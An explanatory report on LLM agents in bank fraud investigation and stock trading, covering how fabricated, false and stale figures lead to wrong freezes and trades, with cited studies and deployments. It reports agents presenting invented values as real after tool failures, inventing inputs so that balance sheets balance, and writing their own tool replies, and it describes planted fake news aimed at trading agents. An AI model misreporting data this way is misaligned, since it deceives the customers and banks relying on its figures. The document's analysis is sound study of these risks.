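# AI agents in bank fraud detection and stock trading, and what happens when they act on false data

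## What an AI agent is, and what counts as false data

Banks and stockbrokers have begun to give investigative and trading work to AI agents. An agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses each step and carries it out through software tools. The LLM has learned from text to produce its output, including numbers, word by word. A bank's agent may investigate a payment that resembles fraud, then freeze the account or recommend that the bank freeze it. A brokerage's agent may read company news and place stock orders. Both jobs use figures such as balances, prices and earnings, and a false figure can lead to a frozen account or a bad trade before any person has looked at it.

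Suppose an agent has instructions to buy 200 shares of a company if its latest quarterly earnings exceed $1.20 per share. The agent requests the figure from a data service, but a fault makes the service return the status "ok" with nothing usable in the earnings field. The agent's model then writes that the company earned $1.31 per share, a plausible figure that appears in no document. Because this figure is above $1.20, the agent sends the order. The company actually earned $1.04 per share, but the order looks ordinary to the brokerage, which fills it a moment later.

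The trade is an invented example, but researchers have reproduced its critical step in the laboratory. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as a bank account balance and forced it to query a tool that returned nothing usable. Under instructions like those of a deployed product, the model never made up a value when the tool reported an error. When the tool returned the status "ok" with a useless value, the outcome depended on the fault. The model did worst when the tool had blacked out the value. In that case 45.3% of answers were dishonest, mostly because the model presented an invented or garbled value as the real one. Across all types of failure, the share was 14.1%. A second Gemini model graded the answers, and a person checked only 30 of them, so the contrast between the two conditions is more reliable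 than the exact percentages.

Agents behave the same way on financial tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), agents that could not open the client files or data services they needed either stalled or made up the inputs. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents that build financial models, found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had invented implausible values. All three studies used test environments, so none measured how often a bank's or a broker's live system does this.

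### Rules, scoring models and agents

People in finance use the word "AI" for at least three technologies, and a false figure has a different effect in each.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote down, such as "hold any transfer above $5,000 to an account the customer has never paid before" or "sell a stock once it falls 8% below its purchase price." The same input always gives the same result, and anyone with access to the rule can see why. A wrong input produces a wrong result, but the rule cannot fill in a missing one.

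A scoring model is a statistical model that takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent or the expected return on a stock tomorrow. Its weights come from past data, so its scores are harder to explain than the result of a rule. The model cannot request more information, and a separate rule or a member of staff decides what happens to the payment.

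An LLM agent decides what to look up and in what order, and it may also take the final action. According to Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte, agents differ from models that only answer a prompt in three ways: they work out their own approach to a goal, connect to tools and other agents, and operate with little or no supervision. Because an agent reads and writes free text, it can interpret a news article or a customer's letter, but it can also make up a balance when the real one is missing.

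Bank fraud detection and stock trading have long used rules and scoring models. *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* (Phillips, 2024) notes that financial markets have used algorithms and machine learning for decades. LLM agents are more recent. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, starts its main search in 2022 because LLM systems began to appear then as complete traders instead of as components for reading text or forecasting prices.

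US bank supervisors make the same distinction. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* reports that in April 2026 three federal agencies updated their guidance on quantitative models, including those for fraud detection, for the first time in 15 years, but left out generative and agentic AI as too new. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for such systems in November.

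Agents have not replaced scoring models or fixed rules. A bank can use its scoring model to pick out suspicious payments, an agent to investigate them, and a fixed rule to limit what the agent may do with the result.

### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

An agent works in a loop. It reads, reasons, calls a tool, and reads the result, then either repeats the cycle or acts. Suppose a bank's agent receives the case of a customer who has sent $4,800 to an account she had never paid before. The agent's software gives the model the case as text. The model writes out what it would need to know to judge the payment, such as whether the customer has recently changed her phone number. Engineers call this step reasoning. Next the model writes a tool call, which is a request to another program containing the tool's name and the details to look up.

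The model can reach the customer database only through ordinary software, which runs the model's request and adds the reply to its input text. Based on the reply, the model may call another tool or place a hold on the account. The hold is also a tool call, except that it changes a record instead of reading one.

Trading agents go through the same cycle. Xia and colleagues divide it into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the outcome of each trade used in the next decision. They contrast this with conventional quantitative models, which predict a price or a return while other systems handle the rest.

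Instructions, tool replies and the model's own earlier output all end up in one running text. Unless the software tracks where each number came from, a figure the model made up two steps ago can be indistinguishable from one in the bank's ledger. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) records an extreme case in which a model sent a tool call and then wrote the tool's reply itself instead of waiting for it.

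An agent can only call tools that someone has connected to it. If no tools are connected, the user has to carry out each step by hand, and the model fills in any information it lacks (Granados, 2026). In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. A brokerage can use the standard to build one connection for many agents instead of a separate one for each.

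The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines hosts as LLM applications that open connections, each handled by a client inside the host, and servers as the services they connect to. A server can offer data to read and tools to run, so a broker's server might let an agent read the positions in an account but offer no tool for placing orders. An agent cannot use MCP to do something the server has no tool for. The protocol fixes the form of requests and replies, but a correctly formatted reply can still contain a wrong price.

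### Fabricated figures, false inputs and stale figures

A fabricated figure, commonly called a hallucination, is a number or fact that the model produced without support from any source it was given. The earnings of $1.31 are an example.

A false input is a number or report that was already false when it reached the agent, through error or deceit. A data vendor may misplace a decimal point and list a $52.00 stock at $5.20. Someone may also plant a falsehood deliberately. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, gives the example of an invented report that a chief executive has been arrested. An agent that sells on this report has read its news feed correctly and followed its instructions. The study cites a precedent from 2013, when attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false news alert. That attack required control of a trusted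 account, but the same kind of falsehood can reach an agent through any text it reads.

A stale figure was once correct but is out of date when the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might value a holding on Monday at Friday's closing price of $48 when the stock has opened at $39. Sethi and colleagues included expired data among the faults they tested. When the tool returned it with the status "ok", 18.6% of the model's answers were dishonest.

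All three lead to the same bad order, but the distinction matters because a check that stops one will let another through.

| Kind of false data | Does the figure appear in a tool's reply? | Does a second, independent source agree? | Is the figure recent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated figure | No, so the check stops it | Usually not, so the check stops it | Unknown, because the figure has no date of origin |
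| False input | Yes, so it passes | No, so the check stops it, unless the second source copied the first | Often yes, so it passes |
| Stale figure | Yes, so it passes | Only a fresher source will disagree | No, so the check stops it |

Some errors are hard to classify as either false input or fabrication by the agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up a company's revenue. A faulty tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported $32,000 as the total across all rows when the true total was $48,750. The study compares answers with the truth, so it counts this one as a fabrication. Judged by where the error began, it is closer to a false input, because the agent correctly added the rows it received. Recomputing the sum from the same rows would also give $32,000, so finding the error would have required a check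 that the table was complete, such as a count of its rows.

False data can also change kind as it passes between agents. Goss and colleagues at Deloitte warn of cascading errors, in which one agent's hallucination becomes an input for others. If an investigating agent makes up a previous fraud report and writes it into the customer's file, the next agent finds it in the bank's own records. The fabrication is now a false input, and a search of that agent's tool replies will find it. This requires only two agents and a shared file, though Goss and colleagues present it as a risk to plan for and do not cite a bank where it has happened.

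### Who runs the agent

Which of these checks anyone can apply depends on who controls the agent, its data and its tools.

A bank's own agents work on the bank's data and under its instructions. Wells Fargo, for instance, is developing custom agents with Google's Agentspace, according to Goss and colleagues. In principle, such a bank can keep every tool reply and check each figure in a case file against those replies. A bank that buys its agent from a vendor sees less of this process. Goss and colleagues note that banks often cannot see how a vendor updates the model or how the agent's memory works.

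A broker's agents run on the broker's platform. The broker selects the models and tools, and the customer tells the agent what to look for and how freely it may trade. Robinhood, a US online brokerage, began offering such agents to its roughly 29 million customers in September 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

Customers can also connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to their account through MCP. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that allow this. Charles Schwab is more restrictive. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot from October 2026 in which traders can connect one AI model. Schwab controls the login, does not let the model move money in client accounts, and blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in as the client.

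With an outside agent, the broker sees the requests that reach its server, but not the article the agent read beforehand or the point at which the model made up a number. The broker can cap or refuse an order, but it has little means of telling whether the order is based on a false figure. That leaves much of the checking to the customer, who also bears the consequences. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood customers are responsible for all trades by an agent they connect, even those it makes without asking.

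Academic prototypes are separate from these systems. Of the studies that Xia and colleagues collected, 80 covered systems that issue trades and track the results in historical data, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. A prototype that trades on historical prices may have no order limits or compliance staff, so its failures show what an agent can do without such controls, but not how often a bank or broker that has them would suffer the same loss.

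### Why an action is harder to undo than an answer

A wrong answer does harm only once someone relies on it. If a memo wrongly says that a company earned $1.31 per share, an analyst can check the company's filing and correct the memo. But if an agent has already bought shares based on that figure, undoing the mistake means selling them at the current market price. If the agent bought 200 shares at $50 and sells them at $46, it loses $800 plus fees.

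Actions in a fraud case vary more in how easily they can be reversed. A bank can lift a mistaken freeze in seconds, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. If an agent releases the hold on a fraudulent transfer, the bank often can't get the money back, because it goes to another bank, where the recipient can withdraw it or send it on.

The OCC's framework reflects this difference. The factors it gives examiners include an action's consequence and reversibility and the system's autonomy, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC uses "agent" loosely here, since a rules-based system needs no LLM. Systems that release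 fraud holds may get closer attention.

Phillips goes further and argues that once an AI agent has disrupted a financial firm or a market, even a quick human response can almost never undo all the damage. He wrote in 2024, before brokers widely offered such agents, and reasoned partly from the flash crash of 2010, so his claim about LLM agents is a forecast. It applies best to agents that act without human approval. If an agent must ask before each trade, a person can still reject the order at no cost. Robinhood makes this confirmation step optional for its customers.

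## How banks detect fraud, from the payment score to the agent's investigation

Banks usually look for fraud in two stages. First, a model scores every payment within a fraction of a second. Then someone investigates the small share with suspicious scores. Bank staff have traditionally done these investigations, but banks are starting to give them to LLM agents.

### How a payment gets its score

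A scoring model takes in a payment as a list of numbers called features. Some features describe the payment itself, such as its amount and the time of day. Others compare it with the customer's past behavior, such as whether she has paid this account before. The rest describe links between accounts, which can suggest fraud even when each payment looks normal on its own. For example, if an account receives money from nine strangers and sends almost all of it on within two days, its owner may be a money mule, someone who moves stolen money for criminals.

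The model combines the features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the bank sets thresholds for acting on it. The bank lets a payment with a low score through and blocks one with a high score. If the score is in between, the bank asks the customer for further verification, such as confirming the payment with a code.

Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026), in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, describe a prototype that carries out this whole stage. A neural network scores the account's last ten transactions as a sequence, a set of thresholds scores unusual amounts and bursts of payments, and a third component scores the account's links to other accounts. The final score is a weighted sum:

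Score = 0.725 × sequence + 0.153 × thresholds + 0.122 × links

A transaction with component scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would therefore get 0.68. At this level the prototype holds the payment, blocks the customer's session and alerts an analyst. Below 0.30 it only logs the payment. Between 0.30 and 0.60 it asks the customer for further proof of identity and places a hold that she can lift herself. From 0.85 it freezes the account. The paper says the system leaves high-risk actions to people, but it lists the freeze among the automated actions, so a customer could lose access to her account before an analyst has looked at the case.

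Despite its title, the paper names no LLM. The prototype is a scoring model connected to fixed rules. On synthetic data, its F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.787 for transactions, against 0.562 for the rules alone. F1 varied widely by type of fraud, and the average over ten types was only 0.303. It was 0.064 for payment redirection, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and gets a company to pay a regular bill into a new account. The amount is normal and only the recipient is new, so the features contain little evidence of fraud.

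For login sessions, the fixed rules beat the prototype on three of six types of attack, with a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on each, which suggests that the simulated attacks were unusually easy to recognize. Walusimbi and Ssentongo say the system needs retraining on real bank data before any bank uses it. They also declare that they plan to sell it through their own company.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) shows how badly synthetic data can mislead. Sharma trained a scoring model on PaySim, a synthetic set of about 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.129% are fraudulent. The first version had an average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds, of 0.998 out of 1 because of a quirk in the simulator. The sender's balance changed by almost exactly the transaction amount in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, compared with only 21.3% of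 legitimate ones. When Sharma removed the sender's balances from the features, average precision fell to 0.768.

Sharma also tested how much features based on links between accounts help. On the full PaySim test set, these link features did not improve average precision. Among transactions with intermediate scores, they improved the ranking of fraud slightly, but the ranking remained poor. Sharma then planted 40 fraud rings in the data, each with five accounts that passed money along. The model caught 30 of the 39 planted transfers in the test set without link features and all 39 with them. Transfers from the same rings also appeared in the training data, so the experiment does not show that the model would recognize a new ring.

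### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its scoring model has a recall of 90%, so 9,000 fraudulent payments raise an alert and 1,000 go through unnoticed. The model also wrongly marks 1% of legitimate payments. There are 9,990,000 of these, so they produce 99,900 false alerts. The precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

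9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900) = 8.3%

About eleven out of twelve alerts are for legitimate payments. The model wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate payments, but there are 999 of them for each fraudulent one. For half of the alerts to be real, the model could wrongly flag only 0.09% of legitimate payments while catching the same share of fraud. The bank could also reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but then more fraud would go through.

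People use the term "false-positive rate" in two ways. In the example it means the share of legitimate payments that raise an alert, which is 1%. It can also mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 92% in the example. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, write that rule-based systems often had false-positive rates above 95%. They almost certainly mean the share of alerts that are false, since no bank could work with a system that flagged 95% of its honest customers. Their paper is a review and does not measure the figure itself.

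If an investigator needs 20 minutes for each alert, the 108,900 alerts in the example take 36,300 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 20 people. Investigators spend most of that time checking payments by honest customers. Sharma cites an estimate by the software company Nasdaq Verafin that false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime.

Agents are meant to reduce this workload by shortening the time people spend on each alert, or by closing some alerts without them. They don't change the number of alerts, which a better scoring model would lower.

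### Why the first stage is rarely an LLM

An LLM could score payments too, but it would struggle to score them fast enough. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, describes a global bank that monitors more than one billion transactions a month, or nearly 400 every second. Walusimbi and Ssentongo's prototype ran on one ordinary processor and needed less than half a millisecond for 95% of its most urgent cases. An LLM typically takes seconds because it writes its answer word by word.

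Cost is a problem even on a small scale. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (Pirmorad, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 2,000 synthetic transactions, half of which were money laundering. For each transaction, the model received a written description of the surrounding accounts and payments and twelve worked examples. Repeating the test on other sets of transactions was too expensive, so Pirmorad estimated the margin of error by resampling the same 2,000 answers.

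The model found 67.7% of the laundering transactions, and 62.7% of those it marked were laundering. The second figure would be far lower in a bank, because half of the test set was criminal. Together, the figures imply that the model wrongly marked about 40% of the legitimate transactions. At that rate, the bank in the example would get about 4 million false alerts instead of 99,900. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a newer model would probably do better, but it would have to cut that rate from about 40% to 1% to match the example.

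Another advantage of scoring models built from decision trees is that a method called TreeSHAP can calculate how much each feature contributed to a score. An analyst can then see, for instance, that the recipient's earlier balance mattered most. An LLM can write an explanation of its verdict, but that explanation is generated text, not a calculation of what produced the verdict.

Pirmorad concludes that a cheap classifier should go first and pass only borderline cases to an LLM.

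### How an agent investigates an alert

When the customer in the earlier example sends $4,800 to a new account, the scoring model gives the payment a high score and the bank's software opens a case. The agent first checks the customer's records, such as her usual payments, her balance and any recent login from a new device.

Next, the agent queries the network of payments around the receiving account. If eight other customers have paid this account for the first time this week, and the money left within hours each time, the account may belong to a money mule. The agent may then search the news and public lists for the people involved, in case one of them has been convicted of fraud or is under sanctions.

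The agent then writes a case summary that sets out the evidence and compares it with known patterns of crime, which investigators call typologies. The agent either closes the alert as a false positive or escalates it to a person, who may file a suspicious activity report. An invented fact in the summary can lead the agent to wrongly close or escalate the alert.

Designs differ mainly in who makes the final decision. FIS (2026), which supplies banks with their core software, is building an agent that collects the evidence and flags the riskiest cases, while an investigator makes every decision. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents that handle an investigation from the alert until the case is closed, with human oversight.

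No public study has tested the whole sequence on a bank's real alerts. Sharma tested an agent's verdicts. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents trace stolen money, and *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tested the news search. The table compares their set-ups with that of Walusimbi and Ssentongo.

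| Study | What the system did | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walusimbi and Ssentongo | Scored transactions and login sessions, then chose a response | Synthetic | Neural network, thresholds and account links; no LLM named |
| Sharma | Scored transactions, then had an agent investigate uncertain ones | Synthetic | Decision-tree classifier, then Llama 3.3 70B |
| Fu and colleagues | Traced stolen cryptocurrency from a few known transfers | 24 real incidents | GPT-6 Astra, with three GPT-5.6 models for comparison |
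| Chernakov and colleagues | Searched the web for evidence of crime by a named person | Real people from public lists | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-Mini |

### Whether an agent's verdict improves on the score

Sharma built the arrangement Pirmorad had proposed. The agent investigated only transactions that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. It could request the details of the transaction, the classifier's score and the five features that mattered most to it, the links of both accounts, and the most similar past frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons in writing.

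The test used 60 cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent got 39 right (65.0%). A rule that flagged every case with a classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud got 43 right (71.7%). The four-case gap could be due to chance, and Llama 3.3 is well behind the best models of 2026. Still, the agent had the classifier's score and much more evidence, and there was no sign in the test that this improved its decisions.

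In all eight cases where the agent and the classifier disagreed, the classifier's score indicated fraud and the agent answered "not fraud". Six of the eight transactions were fraudulent. One was a cash withdrawal of 411,566.70 linked to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 its strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it cleared the transaction because the most similar legitimate case was closer than the most similar fraudulent one. It made this mistake repeatedly, each time with coherent written reasons. Sharma concludes that a plausible explanation is not evidence of a better decision.

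A real queue would contain a much smaller share of fraudulent cases than this sample. In Sharma's full test set, the basic classifier gave 103,165 transactions a score between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 184 of them were fraudulent. Because almost every case in such a queue is legitimate, an agent that tends to clear cases could have high overall accuracy while releasing a large share of the frauds. A bank that tests an agent therefore also needs to know how many frauds it cleared.

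Sharma also proposed a rule for which cases go to a human reviewer. A case does if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the classifier's score is clear, meaning 0.35 or below, or 0.65 or above. A case also goes to a reviewer if the agent answers "escalate", which it never did in 60 cases. All other cases close automatically with the agent's verdict.

The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent had been wrong about both. Of the 58 cases closed automatically, 39 (67.2%) were decided correctly and 19 wrongly. Even if the reviewer had decided both escalated cases correctly, the total would have been 41 out of 60, still below the classifier's 43. The rule cannot detect a case in which the classifier and the agent make the same mistake. Sharma devised the rule after looking at these 60 cases and tested it on the same ones, so it may do worse on new cases.

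### How well agents follow stolen money

Criminals usually split stolen money, mix it with other money and send it on to other accounts, so an investigator has to decide which transfers to follow. Fu and colleagues tested agents on this task using 24 real cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025. Transfers on the Ethereum network are public, so the test could include 5.05 million of them.

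For each incident, the agent started from a few known transfers. Its tools could list an account's incoming and outgoing transfers, search by date and asset type, and suggest where someone had exchanged one asset for another. After at most 50 rounds, the agent had to submit a list of the transfers it considered part of the case. Fu and colleagues compared this list with labels from two earlier studies of the same incidents.

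GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.8% precision and 59.7% recall over the 24 cases. In one of its best runs, on the Vulcan Forged case, it started from nine known transfers and submitted 712, all of which matched the labels.

In the three largest cases, by contrast, the agent found less than 2% of the relevant transfers, which numbered more than 48,000 in each case. In the Bybit case, 94% of the 2,085 transfers it submitted were correct, but there were 199,518 to find. A reviewer who checked only the submitted transfers would find few mistakes and could easily think the investigation was complete.

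The agent had other problems in smaller cases. In the Bitpoint case, it found 49 of the 52 relevant transfers but submitted 648, more than nine in ten of which were not labeled as relevant. A list like this could lead a bank to investigate many innocent customers. In the BadgerDAO case, the tools returned all 189 relevant transfers, but the agent submitted only one of them. Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent left out had an amount of zero.

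In the Bybit case, all four models submitted mostly correct transfers, but they differed greatly in how many they left out after retrieving them. GPT-6 Astra submitted 52% of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5% of theirs. However, Astra had retrieved only about 2% of all the relevant transfers.

A bank's investigation is harder because the bank usually can't follow the money once it reaches another bank, whereas the agents in this test could look up every account in the case. The agents also knew from the start that a crime had taken place, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would recognize false alerts, which make up most of a bank's queue. GPT-6 Astra ran only once on each of the 24 cases, so its figures for some of them might differ in another run.

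### Searching the news about a customer

Banks also check whether a customer appears in reports of crime or corruption, a task compliance staff call adverse media screening. A keyword search produces many false matches. Chernakov and colleagues give the example of "arrested development of the project", which a search for "arrested" would find.

Their system searches Google for the person's name and retrieves the first ten results. For each page, an LLM rates from 0 to 1 whether the page describes a person of this name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. The model then combines the ratings into a final score with a written justification.

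Chernakov and colleagues tested the system on four groups of real people. Well-published computer scientists, who presumably had clean records, had average scores between 0.015 and 0.029, depending on the model. Politicians and other public officials averaged less than 0.09, people on the watchlists of financial regulators averaged between 0.167 and 0.179, and people under US sanctions averaged between 0.730 and 0.863.

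The two extreme groups were easy to tell apart, partly because of how the study chose them. A web search for a sanctioned person is likely to return the sanctions list itself, and a search for a prolific researcher returns mostly research. Most bank customers belong to neither group. The study reports no precision or recall, so it does not show how many honest people would score above a given threshold. The people on regulators' watchlists are closer to the cases a bank needs to find, and their average score was much nearer to the researchers' than to the sanctioned group's.

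The system may also confuse people who share a name. Its first check is only whether a page describes someone with the customer's name, so a page about a convicted fraudster with the same name would pass. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding details such as a date of birth. They also acknowledge that the model may invent justifications, and suggest having a person review them. The system reads only English sources and gives an old report the same weight as a recent one.

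### What banks have put into use

The most detailed results from banks concern scoring models rather than LLM agents. The global bank in the HKMA report replaced its fixed rules with a machine-learning model developed with a cloud company. The bank reports 60% fewer false positives, two to four times as much suspicious activity detected, and investigations that take about half as long, but the HKMA report does not explain how the bank measured these results. In the example of 10 million payments, 60% fewer false positives would reduce false alerts from 99,900 to 39,960 and raise precision from 8% to 18%.

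A second bank in the report has a system closer to the investigation described above. The report calls it Bank B, but the name of OCBC, a Singapore bank, appears on a diagram. A machine-learning model first ranks the alerts, and another model adds a risk score for the customer as a whole. The diagram also lists an agent, marked as a proof of concept (a trial), that writes investigation reports. HKMA gives no results for this agent.

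OCBC has gone further with checks on new customers by deploying an agentic system called HELIOS. According to The Asian Banker's *How is OCBC using agentic AI to cut private banking onboarding times?*, HELIOS researches wealthy clients before the first meeting and points out missing information. OCBC says its staff remain responsible for review and decisions. The bank plans to extend the system to ongoing customer monitoring, which would bring it closer to fraud work.

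OCBC's private bank, Bank of Singapore, uses another agentic tool, SOWA, to write reports on where a client's wealth comes from. WealthBriefingAsia reports that SOWA has cut the time needed for each report from about ten days to one hour. According to Family Wealth Report, the client's relationship manager reviews and refines each draft before it goes to the compliance team. Neither account gives an error rate for the reports.

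RegTech Analyst's *AI agents drive automation in financial crime compliance* says the US firm Raymond James uses agents from the software company WorkFusion, which review alerts about customers whose names resemble entries on sanctions lists and watchlists. The claim comes from WorkFusion, which sells the agents.

There is less evidence about the wider industry. The Federal Reserve says financial institutions are experimenting with generative AI. It cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 76% of institutions considered fraud-related uses their most valuable opportunity for the technology, but this figure does not show how many have adopted it for fraud work. McKinsey estimates that AI raises investigators' productivity by 15 to 20% when it only assists them, and argues that agents can achieve more. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so its estimate is not independent.

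FIS announced its Financial Crimes AI Agent in May 2026. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude, and BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first to deploy it. Both banks were still "in development" at the time, and FIS planned a general release for the second half of the year. In the announcement, FIS promises to shorten investigations "from hours to minutes" in one place and "from days to minutes" in another, but it reports no measured results for either claim. FIS says it will evaluate the agent on cost per case, low-value manual work and review time per case. An agent could do well on all three measures while wrongly closing cases of real money laundering.

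## How a trading agent turns information into an order

A trading agent takes in prices, account data and news, and must produce a short instruction that a brokerage can execute. Many academic designs divide this work among several roles, much as an investment firm divides it among its staff. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic trading schemes and describes the typical roles as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Each role is an LLM with its own instructions, and one model can play all of them. These designs matter outside universities because, according to Wang and Saxena, people who build trading agents copy a few of them.

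### One decision from the first price to the filled order

Suppose a customer has put $20,000 into an account for her agent and asked it to look for undervalued manufacturers. The agent is considering an industrial pump maker whose shares trade at $50.

The analysts go first. One requests recent prices and finds that the stock has fallen 6% in a week. Another reads the latest quarterly report, which shows that earnings per share rose from $1.10 to $1.30. A third searches the news and finds that a water utility has placed a large order. The agent also checks the account, which holds $20,000 in cash and no shares in the company. Each analyst then writes a short report.

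Two researchers argue over these reports. One argues for buying because earnings are up 18% while the price is down. The other argues against it because the utility's order may not repeat and the company has borrowed heavily. They may answer each other for several rounds before a manager role decides which case is stronger. The researchers usually work from the analysts' reports, so their debate is more likely to expose a weak argument than a wrong number. If the analyst copied the earnings incorrectly, both researchers will use the wrong figure.

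Suppose the manager recommends buying $6,000 worth of shares. A risk role points out that this would put 30% of the account into one company and suggests $3,000 instead. The trader role receives this comment as text and can follow or ignore it. In some designs, the trader proposes an order before the risk role comments, but its comments are still advice from a model.

The trader role then turns the discussion into an order with a few fixed fields:

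- Action: buy
- Quantity: 60 shares
- Order type: limit, at $50.00
- Valid until: end of the day

A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, while a market order accepts whatever price is available. The agent sends the order as a tool call. The brokerage's software checks that the account has enough cash, then passes the order to the market. The brokerage receives only the order's fields and none of the discussion behind it.

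Academic prototypes usually leave out this last step. Code is public for seven of the 15 schemes, and Wang and Saxena found no way to execute orders in any of them. These programs produce a decision, and a simulation assumes that the trade took place. Four of the seven also lack a component that their papers or documentation describe. QuantAgent, for example, has no risk agent. A diagram of the roles is therefore poor evidence of what a program does before it trades.

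### Adaptive and procedural agents

The pump maker's case went through fixed stages. An agent built this way is called procedural because its programmers decided which steps it takes and in what order. In an adaptive agent, the model chooses each next step.

An adaptive agent might start with the same quarterly report, notice the borrowing, and look up when the debt is due. If most of it was due within six months, the agent could drop the idea without reading any news. A procedural agent would have completed every stage and might never have looked at the repayment dates, because none of its stages included that check.

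The same freedom lets an adaptive agent skip something important. It may stop after one favorable article and never open the quarterly report. Its path can also change between runs, so a developer who has tested it on a hundred cases may not have seen the path it takes on the next one. A procedural agent is easier to test because the developer can examine each stage separately, and its running time is easier to predict. But its sequence has no step for going back to correct an early mistake.

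Many designs combine fixed steps with steps the agent chooses. For example, the sequence of analysts, researchers and trader can be fixed while each analyst chooses its own searches. False data can enter the two types of design at different points, which matters in tests that feed agents false prices and news.

Other systems don't use the LLM to decide individual trades. Wang and Saxena, following an earlier survey, distinguish trader agents, which decide whether to buy, hold or sell, from alpha miners, which look for signals that predict returns. "Alpha" is the industry's word for returns beyond those of the market. Xia and colleagues list AlphaAgent as an example of an alpha miner. It proposes signals as computer code, tests them and discards the weak ones. Ordinary software can then calculate the remaining signals and trade on them without an LLM. The two kinds of agent often work together,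 with an alpha miner supplying signals to a trader agent.

### How slow decisions make prices stale

Each role in a multi-role design has to finish writing before the next one can respond. The analysts can work at the same time, but the researchers have to wait for the analysts' reports, and the trader has to wait for the outcome of the debate. A decision that involves 16 successive model calls of 15 seconds each would take 240 seconds.

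In one reported comparison, TradingAgents, a well-known multi-role system, took over 240 seconds per decision in its fastest tested configuration, while conventional algorithmic trading took under 0.1 seconds. Faster models or fewer rounds of debate would narrow the gap, but TradingAgents would have to run at least 2,400 times faster to close it.

Meanwhile the market keeps moving. If price changes are roughly random over short periods, the size of a typical move grows with the square root of the delay:

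Typical move = typical daily move × √(delay ÷ length of the trading day)

A $50 stock that typically moves 1.9% over the regular US trading day of 23,400 seconds typically moves 0.19%, or about 10 cents, in 240 seconds. In 0.1 seconds, it typically moves about 0.2 cents. On an order for 60 shares, an agent that takes 240 seconds to act typically sees the total price change by about $6 before it trades.

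This hardly matters to someone who plans to hold the shares for a year, but it matters a great deal to an agent that trades many times a day and aims to gain 0.1% on each trade, because the price typically moves by more than that while the agent is still processing the information. Annanay Kapila, a former quantitative trader who now runs a derivatives exchange, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*. He considers an LLM the wrong tool for predicting a stock's price one second ahead.

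The formula applies to ordinary market conditions, but agents often trade on news, when prices move much faster. Suppose the pump maker's stock jumps to $50.60 while the agent's researchers are still arguing. A market order for 60 shares would then cost $36 more than the agent had planned. The limit order at $50.00 would avoid the extra cost, but it would fill only if the price fell back to $50.00.

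A fall in the price is more dangerous. Suppose the water utility cancels its order two minutes after the news analyst has finished, and the stock drops to $46. The agent's limit order reaches the market two minutes later and fills immediately at about $46, because the limit only stops the agent from paying more than $50. The agent pays less than it expected, but its reason for buying is gone. It could detect the drop by requesting a new price just before sending the order, but it would then have to reconsider whether to buy at all instead of just entering a lower price, and that could take another four minutes.

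### Robinhood's agents

On May 27, the broker Robinhood (2026) announced a way for ordinary customers to connect outside trading agents. The customer opens a separate account and deposits money into it, and the agent can trade only in that account. However, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

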